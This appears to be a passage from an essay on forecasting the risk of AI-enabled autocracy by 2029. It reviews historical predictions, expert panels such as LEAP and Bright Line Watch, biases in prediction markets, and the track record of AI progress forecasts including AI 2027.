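The people who publish dates may also be unusually optimistic. In the 1970s the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed roughly ten times as many researchers as are known to have made public predictions by then. Most of them thought human-level AI would take until after 2014, which made them far more cautious than the few researchers who are usually quoted.

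Some of the old predicted dates for AI now look good. Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by passing for a person in conversation. In 2025 a language model convinced most judges that it was human in a five-minute version of the test. Someone who dismissed all predicted dates for AI in 2012 because 15 of them had failed would have been unprepared for the next decade.

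Armstrong and Sotala suggest that people can predict the results of steady work, such as the shrinking of computer chips, much better than they can predict insights. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had then been open for more than 150 years. Much of AI's recent progress has come from steady growth in computing power, which helps to explain why some forecasts of AI capability did well. Forecasters have no comparable trend to use when predicting whether an army will obey an illegal order.

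### Four upheavals with a date attached

In a speech to American scientists in December 1960, the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said that either countries would restrict nuclear weapons or the arms race would accelerate. If it accelerated, he said, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and it was certain that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off".

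China tested its first bomb in 1964, within Snow's six years. But by the end of 1970, no one had used a nuclear weapon in war since his warning. Snow's defenders can point out that the warning was conditional, and that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963. The arms race still accelerated, and the combined American and Soviet stockpiles nearly doubled during the decade.

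Snow argued that if enough states made enough bombs, accident, folly or madness would eventually set some off. This was a good argument that the danger was real, but it couldn't support the deadline he set. If the risk was 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear explosion in war within ten years was just under 10%, and it would take about 230 years to reach 90%. Forecasts of AI autocracy can likewise set a deadline when the argument behind them shows only that the danger is real.

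In March 1964 a group of academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They wrote that computers and self-regulating machines were creating "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor". *The Triple Revolution* argued that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, so the government should guarantee everyone an income as a right. This argument is close to the economic part of what Kulveit and colleagues now call gradual disempowerment.

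The memorandum gave no deadline, but its signatories believed the new era had already begun. Instead, American unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and the number of jobs more than doubled over the following half-century. The computers of 1964 could do very little of what workers did, and rising demand created work faster than machines removed it. Pauling and the others had apparently mistaken the aftermath of a recession for a permanent change. Their failed prediction shows how easily clever people can read a transformation into a few bad years of employment figures. It doesn't show that the mechanism is impossible, because AI in 2026 can do a great deal that those computers couldn't.

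In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions of people that decade, far fewer than he had predicted, and the world's death rate fell.

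Farmers had adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more with fertiliser and irrigation. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1967 and 1971. These seeds were already in Indian fields when Ehrlich was writing, so he missed a change that people could already have known about. He later altered the text to read "the 1970s and 1980s", which extended the prediction by a decade without explaining what had gone wrong.

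Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, came much closer. In his essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, finished in 1969, he predicted that it would not. He thought that its rigid bureaucracy was losing the ability to correct itself, and that a long war with China, starting between 1975 and 1980, would bring down the regime. He expected the non-Russian nationalities to break away then and Germany to reunite.

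The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, seven years after Amalrik's date. The republics broke away and Germany reunited, as he expected, but there was no war with China. The collapse followed reforms by Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power only in 1985. Amalrik was right that the state was weak but wrong about what would bring it down. In 1984 his forecast would have been judged a complete failure, and most Western specialists, who expected the Soviet Union to last, would have scored better. A forecaster who expects AI autocracy by 2029 could likewise be wrong about that and still understand the danger better than forecasters who score higher.

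### Upheavals that few people predicted

Revolutions have surprised both revolutionaries and intelligence agencies. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience of young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and the tsar abdicated within two months. In August 1978 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that Iran was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation. The shah fled five months later.

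The revolutions of 1989 are the best-documented case. In January of that year the East German leader, Erich Honecker, said the Berlin Wall could still be standing in 50 or 100 years. It opened in November. A few months later, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 76% said it had surprised them completely, and only 5% said they had expected it.

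The economist Timur Kuran, who cited that poll in *Now Out of Never* (1991), argued that such surprises are inherent in revolutions. In a dictatorship, people hide what they think. Each person will protest openly only if enough others already are, and the number required is that person's threshold. Nobody knows anyone else's threshold, and people may not know their own.

Suppose that in a group of ten, one person will protest alone, two will join once they see two protesters, and the other seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. The first person protests and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Now suppose a friend's arrest makes one of the people who needed to see two protesters willing to join after seeing one. That person joins, which brings in the next, and so on until all ten are protesting. A small change in one person's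 willingness was enough to bring out the whole group, and an observer who surveyed the group beforehand would have heard nine people profess their loyalty.

Kuran's model implies that calm is weak evidence of a country's stability. If a country looks calm both when it is stable and when one arrest could set off an uprising, the likelihood ratio of the calm is near 1. A coup also depends on what each officer expects the others to do, so generals' public praise for the constitution is weak evidence that they won't stage one. However, a government that used AI to read everyone's messages might identify the few people who would start an uprising and detain them first, so an AI autocracy might not fall as East Germany did.

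Technology also sometimes jumps. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, searched for single advances that broke sharply from the previous trend. By 2020 it had found ten that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the old rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, and the transatlantic telegraph cable, measured by how fast a message could cross the ocean. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, their count doesn't measure how often jumps happen, but it is enough to show that a smooth trend can break. But a jump in technology need not bring the upheaval people expect. The atomic bomb was among the largest jumps on the list, and the war that Snow thought certain did not follow.

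### Why there is no clean success rate

None of the four dated predictions came true on time, but some such predictions do. In January 1848 Alexis de Tocqueville warned the French parliament that it was sleeping on a volcano, and a revolution overthrew the king within a month. People who collect failed predictions leave that example out. Ehrlich and Snow are famous partly because they were wrong, and writers who want to mock forecasters cite them first. Enthusiasts favor successes instead, as Kurzweil's 86% shows, so neither kind of list is a fair sample.

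A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the worst damage never happened. Someone who looked only at outcomes would count this as a failed prediction, like Ehrlich's. If governments respond to warnings about AI by strictly limiting who controls military systems, the absence of an AI autocracy in 2029 would be weak evidence that the warnings were unjustified.

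That defence is easy to abuse, because it can excuse any failed prediction. One check is whether the forecaster said beforehand what would avert the disaster. Snow did, so the treaties of the 1960s count a little in his favour. Ehrlich said that no emergency programme could prevent the famines, so he can't claim that one did. Another check is to compare places that responded with places that didn't. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing computers that might misread the date, and very little went wrong. But very little went wrong in countries that had done much less either, which suggests that at least part of the alarm was unnecessary.

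The historical record can also understate the risk of disasters that leave no survivors. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone able to write its history, every historian would find a record without one, whatever the risk had been. This bias is smaller for events that only some people would survive, and it barely affects forecasts of autocracy, because a dictatorship leaves plenty of witnesses. It matters most for an AI takeover that killed everyone, since never having observed one doesn't show that the risk is low.

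Even without that bias, we can check forecasts against only one course of history. In 1997 Tetlock asked his forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation specialists gave 11% on average and the others 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but Tetlock and colleagues point out that a single nuclear strike would have reversed the ranking. The outcome also doesn't show how large the risk was. If it had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of no nuclear strike in 25 years.

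### How the choice of cases changes the answer

The nuclear questions also show how much a base rate depends on which cases a forecaster counts. Tetlock's two groups each considered 21 candidates, chosen because it was easy to imagine them building a bomb. India, Pakistan and North Korea openly became nuclear powers. Two of them appeared on both lists, so five of the 42 questions had positive answers, a rate of 12% over 25 years, or about 1.5% over three years.

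If Tetlock had asked about every country, there would have been roughly 400 questions and the same five positive answers. The rate would then have been 1.25% over 25 years, or 0.15% over three, a tenth of the rate for the questions he did ask. Both calculations are defensible. Including countries like Fiji makes the rate misleadingly low for Pakistan, but leaving them out requires someone to judge in advance which countries are plausible candidates, and that judgement is already part of the forecast.

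The choice of comparison is just as awkward for a flat prediction that AI will bring autocracy or mass disempowerment by 2029. None of the four dated predictions above that society was about to be transformed came true. Four cases are too few to support a success rate of zero, so a common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives one in six, or 17%. For the three science fiction writers' predictions about technology's effect on the economy and culture, the success rate is 61 out of 173, or 35%.

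The four cases resemble the claim about AI more closely than Arb's 173 predictions do, but they are famous failures. Arb collected its predictions more systematically, but many were about modest changes, and they had horizons of decades. A flat prediction of a political transformation within three years should do worse than 35%, and probably worse than 17%, because even the 15 years Amalrik allowed were not enough.

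These rates apply only to people who assert that the upheaval will happen. Most of the researchers who give numbers in this debate don't assert that. If Davidson gives a coup a 10% chance over 30 years, he thinks it probably won't happen, and the failed predictions of Snow and Ehrlich are no reason to cut his 10% to a sixth. Checking whether 10% is right would take dozens of comparable forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has those for events that have never happened.

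## What expert panels and prediction markets say

Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of a coup is one person's judgement. Expert panels and prediction markets combine many people's judgements, which usually cancels out some of their individual errors. No panel or market appears to have estimated the chance of AI autocracy by the end of 2029, but several have covered closely related questions.

### The panel and its scenarios

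The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three monthly surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

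Each question comes with resolution criteria, and panelists earn more if their forecasts score well. When the answer is a number, they give a median and usually the 25th and 75th percentiles, the values they think the result has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who replied. Employees of the top AI companies were underrepresented. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for both, and the results hardly changed. But the institute chose its experts for what they know about AI and its effects. Few of them study how democracies fall, and reweighting can't supply that knowledge.

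LEAP often asks for separate forecasts depending on how far AI has advanced by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but human-run laboratories still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, and does years of research in days or weeks. A moderate scenario lies between them. All three describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it that way.

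The slow scenario already looks dated, since AI agents can now do more software work than it describes. Anyone using the panel's conditional forecasts therefore has reason to give that scenario less weight than the panelists did.

### Authoritarian states among the ten largest economies

In LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian today. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay about the same (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

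The median expert was more worried about a world with rapid AI progress, giving a roughly 25% chance of four or more authoritarian states and a 5% chance of five or more. The institute describes the first outcome as two of the group's eight current democracies turning authoritarian. Those democracies are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

The LEAP question counts a country as authoritarian only if it scores 4.00 or below on the EIU's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. Countries scoring from 4.01 to 6.00 are "hybrid regimes" and don't count. At the pace of its decline in 2025, the United States would take about 18 years to reach 4.00. India is on the list of eight democracies even though V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy. A country could therefore meet V-Dem's condition in the autocracy question long before the EIU classified it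 as authoritarian.

The panel's 25% is for a deeper fall than the autocracy question requires, over a much longer period, whether or not AI is the cause.

Panelists who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, and would widen the range of possible political outcomes, mostly on the less democratic side. The best argument for no change is the historical record. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes full democracies as extremely stable. But, like Treisman's hazard rates, that record comes from a world without AI that can do every job.

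The published figures leave out the case closest to the autocracy question, in which a single democracy falls. If each of the eight democracies had an independent 12% chance of turning authoritarian, there would be a 25% chance that at least two did and a 6% chance that at least three did. Both figures are close to the panel's answers. The chance of at least one would then be 64%. But if AI threatened all eight at once, so that no democracy fell alone, the chance of at least one would be the same as the chance of at least two, or 25%. The panel's answers don't show which case is closer to what its members believe.

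The same experts think mass death from AI is much less likely. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

### How likely the panel thinks rapid progress is

An overall forecast also requires a probability for the rapid scenario. LEAP's best-known figure for it comes from the first survey, in which the institute asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but it is a predicted share of panelists, which is not quite a probability.

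The 23% figure is at most the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". An expert who is certain that opinion will be divided, with 23% of panelists choosing "rapid", could reasonably answer 23%. So could an expert who sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Critics pointed out this ambiguity in November 2025, and the institute reworded the result as a forecast of what panelists will say.

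The answer format can matter even more for rare events. In 2023 the institute published a survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. A panel's estimate of 1% or 2% for a coup could therefore depend a good deal on the answer format.

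Summaries can add distortions. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on an earlier LEAP survey left out nuance from the full report.

The panel's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, provides a check on the 23%. It asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, with AGI defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance by 2039.

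These answers fit badly with the 23%. The rapid scenario should be much less likely than AGI by 2039, because it requires AI to rival the very best people, including in physical work, and to do so nine years sooner. Spreading the 20% evenly over the years to 2039 gives about 7% by the end of 2030.

Some of the conflict comes from how the institute asked the questions and combined the answers. The 23% is an average, which a few very confident experts can pull up, while the 20% is an approximation made by multiplying medians. "Rapid" also only had to be the best match of three descriptions, whereas AGI had to meet a strict definition in every occupation. Even so, 23% probably overstates how likely the panel thought the full rapid scenario was.

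The two figures give a rough range for the overall forecast. If w is the probability of rapid progress and x is the chance of at least four authoritarian states without it, the total is

w × 25% + (1 − w) × x.

If x is 5%, the total is about 6% when w is 7% and about 10% when w is 23%. Both totals are consistent with the panel's median forecast of no change, because a median doesn't move when an unlikely outcome becomes a little more likely. The assumption about x matters as much as the panel's numbers. If x were 10%, the totals would be about 11% and 13%.

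The panel may also have been too cautious about the speed of AI. Between the first and eighth surveys, its experts slightly raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040. Those answers predate METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed. Someone who keeps x at 5% and now gives rapid progress an even chance would arrive at 15%. But the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of the extra danger would come after the 2029 deadline.

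### What political scientists expect

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists which kind of political system the United States would have in 2032. This question has a nearer deadline, though it doesn't mention AI. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives their average probabilities.

| System in 2032 | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on those in power | 24% |
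| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections, weak checks | 27% |
| Leaders whom voters can't remove and who face no real checks | 8% |

The last row is similar to the autocracy question, except that it doesn't require AI to have been necessary. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, 8% by 2032 implies about 4% by the end of 2029. That is about twenty times the three-year risk in Treisman's model under V-Dem's definition.

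There are good reasons to think 8% is too high. It is an average, so a few high answers could have raised it. If one political scientist in twenty answered 80% and the rest answered 4%, the average would be about 8%. Bright Line Watch's experts also have a record of being too pessimistic. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) corrects their forecasts of six specific events for this, but not the 8%. 41% of the experts thought that American elections were already unfair and tilted, four months before the governing party lost both houses of Congress. A party can lose a tilted election, but the result should still lower the estimate.

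The experts also expected American democracy to score 72 out of 100 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028 and 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump does, compared with 60 in July.

### What the markets ask, and their prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 18 cents suggests a probability of about 18%. Polymarket uses real money and Manifold uses play money. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, so it is not strictly a market. The site takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*.

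None of these sites appears to have a question on an AI-enabled coup. The nearest is Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which began as one of the Forecasting Research Institute's early indicators of catastrophe. The others concern American democracy and don't mention AI:

- Manifold's *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States* pays out if any EIU report published before 2030 calls the country a hybrid or authoritarian regime. The report for 2029 will come out too late to count.
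- Manifold's *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?* requires a "fundamental ending" of American democracy that several major news organisations declare.
- Metaculus' *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy* has a much lower bar, the loss of V-Dem's liberal label.

The March 2026 prices below come from *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), an essay that argues against relying on them.

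| Event | Site | Probability | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment before 2030 | Manifold | 34% | December 2025 | 5 |
| EIU stops calling the US a democracy before 2030 | Manifold | 18% | October 2025 | 20 |
| The same event | Metaculus | 17% | March 2026 | – |
| "The end of Democracy as we know it" under Trump | Manifold | 23% | March 2026 | – |
| Trump keeps executive power past 2028 | Metaculus | 3% | March 2026 | – |
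| Trump wins the 2028 presidential election | Polymarket | 2% | March 2026 | – |
| US remains a liberal democracy until 2030 | Metaculus | 82% | January 2025 | 66 |

The forecasts of 3% and 23% differ mostly because they are about different events. For example, a president could end democracy by rigging an election for a chosen successor, without staying in office himself. The last forecast has already failed, because V-Dem withdrew the label within a year. Yet Nord and colleagues judged that American elections were still largely unaffected.

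A longer-range forecast for the United States is also well above LEAP's threshold. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020), from 56 forecasters, was an EIU score of 7.06, still a democracy. Manifold's *Will the United States degrade into a 'Hybrid Regime'* had a price of 33% in September 2024, with 16 traders. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since the score could fall below 6 and recover by 2040, but a one-in-three chance of falling that low is hard to reconcile with a median as high as 7.06.

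### Why prices mislead on rare and distant events

On a market that pays no interest, a long wait for the payout keeps the prices of unlikely events too high. Suppose everyone is certain that an event won't happen in the next three years, but the contract trades at 5 cents. A trader can bet against it by paying 95 cents and collecting $1 at the end, a gain of 5.3%. A savings account at 4% a year would earn 12.5% over the same period. Betting against the event earns more than the savings account only if the contract costs more than about 11 cents, so the market could imply an 11% chance of an event that everyone considers impossible.

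Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this bias in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early prediction exchange. More than 100 days before a market's deadline, prices were about 5 to 11 percentage points too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Polymarket has paid 4% a year on some long-dated political contracts since September 2025, which should remove most of the problem for those contracts. Metaculus never had the problem because its forecasters don't tie up money.

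The March 2026 essay cites Page and Clemen but concludes that markets underestimate the threat to American democracy. Their finding suggests that markets overestimate the chance of events with low prices, as a commenter on the essay noticed. The essay also contrasts five months of nearly flat prices with a 14-point fall in Bright Line Watch's expert ratings, but the ratings fell between November 2024 and April 2025, and the prices start in October 2025. From September 2025 to early 2026, the experts' rating rose slightly, from 54 to 57, so the steady prices were closer to expert opinion than the essay suggests.

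A catastrophe can push prices in the opposite direction because winners may never collect. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a contract that pays $1 is worth only 5 cents to a trader who sees an even chance of being paid when it does. A bet on human extinction is worth nothing at any probability. Winners might still be paid under an AI autocracy, but the new rulers could close the exchange, freeze accounts or frighten the news organisations that are supposed to declare the result. The points and reputation that forecasters earn on Metaculus might also be of little use under a dictatorship.

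These two biases don't cancel out neatly, because the first depends on interest rates and the time left, and the second on what the world would be like after the event. Nobody can infer traders' probability from a price of 5% without knowing the size of both biases.

Two of the markets are so small that their prices are closer to the opinions of a few enthusiasts than to the judgement of a crowd. The Manifold contract on the EIU's classification rose from 11% in July 2025, when it had 19 traders, to 18% in October, when it had 20. Only about 230 units of play money changed hands in between, and the site gives new users 1,000. The 34% for administrative disempowerment is even less informative, because the five traders in that market had bet only 65 units in total.

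Forecasts may also reflect the details of a question's rules. One Metaculus question on an American civil war resolves as "yes" only if at least 500 people die in combat within six months, and only after the president has invoked the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops at home. On another site, the price on whether the United States would still be a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term moved by 18 points because of a suggested rule change, though nothing had changed in the country.

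The 2% and 3% prices for Trump are the most useful of these for the near term because the events are clearly defined and the deadlines are near, but they cover only one man and one way of holding on to power.

### The question nobody has asked a panel

Several surveys have asked closely related questions. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, and 68% expected AI's productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. That result concerns wealth, and people can lose income without losing the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes LEAP's tenth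 survey, which moved on to AI's possible benefits, such as longer lives and faster growth.

Forecasters have given mass disempowerment even less attention. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, which is far from the collapse that the disempowerment question requires. No panel appears to have estimated the chance that voting, strikes and protest will stop changing policy.

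No panel appears to have answered the autocracy question itself, either. A survey could divide it into the chance that a large democracy falls by the end of 2029 and the chance that, if one does, AI was indispensable. Political scientists know more about the first, and they would need to work with AI researchers on the second. Both groups could also answer assuming that AI reaches LEAP's rapid scenario by the end of 2027, which would leave two years for its political effects to appear before the deadline. Half the respondents could answer in percentages and the other half in the form "1 in X", to show how much the wording affected the results.

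## How accurate recent AI forecasts have been

Researchers have scored several large sets of AI forecasts made since 2020. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. They overestimated some reactions from voters, employers and governments and underestimated others. A forecast of AI autocracy depends on those reactions as much as on the technology.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Their forecasts ranged from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction, and they could earn money by persuading one another. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

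| Median estimate | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

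The experts were an unusual group. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been those most interested in the subject.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

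| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though even the experts thought the olympiad result very unlikely. If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four resulted from rapid progress in language models, so the evidence is much weaker. The experts' average probability was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5, which is probably nearer the truth.

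Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Many of the questions were not about AI, and the experts were less accurate on green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and AI happened to be a field where progress was fast.

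Individual forecasters also failed to beat two rules that require no expertise: assume nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate but still didn't beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who predicts every year that there will be no AI autocracy will likewise be right until the first year there is one.

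The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their long-run estimates, hoping to learn whose long-run estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation. One reason may be that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. When both groups make the same prediction, its outcome can't show which group understands the long run better.

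### Faster than almost everyone expected

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than once. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters were still predicting scores that were too low. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made the best-calibrated forecasts.

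People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people, mostly its own readers, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

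| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
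| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents' forecasts for mathematics and machine learning were almost exactly right, but they underestimated customer spending on AI by a factor of two and overestimated public concern about it by a factor of three. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they didn't have as much good data to extrapolate from.

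The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. Across the whole survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later, but not much less accurate either.

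Since then, AI has advanced faster than even many optimistic forecasts predicted. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems, which its AI agents had found. Even Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, had put the chance of AI solving one of these problems by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

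Todd was also on the LEAP panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists predicted, but it reached 94% that September. He blames part of the error on doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued.

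Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That record is much better than their critics expected, but a threefold delay could easily push an event predicted for 2028 past the end of 2029.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Kokotajlo and colleagues included many checkable predictions in *AI 2027* and have graded them twice. For the first grading, in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how far each measure had moved with how far it was predicted to move by then. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

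Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace depends on how they combined the measures. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, so they preferred to average by category.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to project when AI would fully automate coding. Part of the rise came from dropping some older predictions rather than from faster progress. These included predictions for mid-2025 test scores, which were much higher than the actual scores. But revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario projected the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

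The developers of the forecast graded it themselves, so an outside count is useful even if it is informal. An AI practitioner in Hamburg has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions. By spring 2026, 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four were behind, and the other 22 were only starting to show or couldn't yet be tested. "On track" is a generous category, because a prediction for 2027 can be on track and still fail. Capabilities mostly arrived later than predicted, but several security risks arrived earlier. For example, a model in the scenario becomes very good at hacking in early 2027, and Anthropic's Mythos reached a similar level about a year sooner.

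The scenario was less accurate about who would control AI and how governments would respond. It put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found a lead of two months at most. In the scenario, China's government also merged the country's AI projects and concentrated its computing power by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project accepts that this doesn't seem to have happened, although the scenario was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind. The project calls its forecast of public attention to AI its "biggest predictive error", because attention hasn't risen in the survey it had chosen as a measure.

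A smaller lead makes it harder for one company to overpower everyone else, and the United States has less reason to hand emergency powers to a few people because China hasn't centralised. On those two points the world has so far been somewhat safer than the scenario. The lack of public attention is less reassuring, since people who aren't paying attention are less likely to resist a seizure of power.

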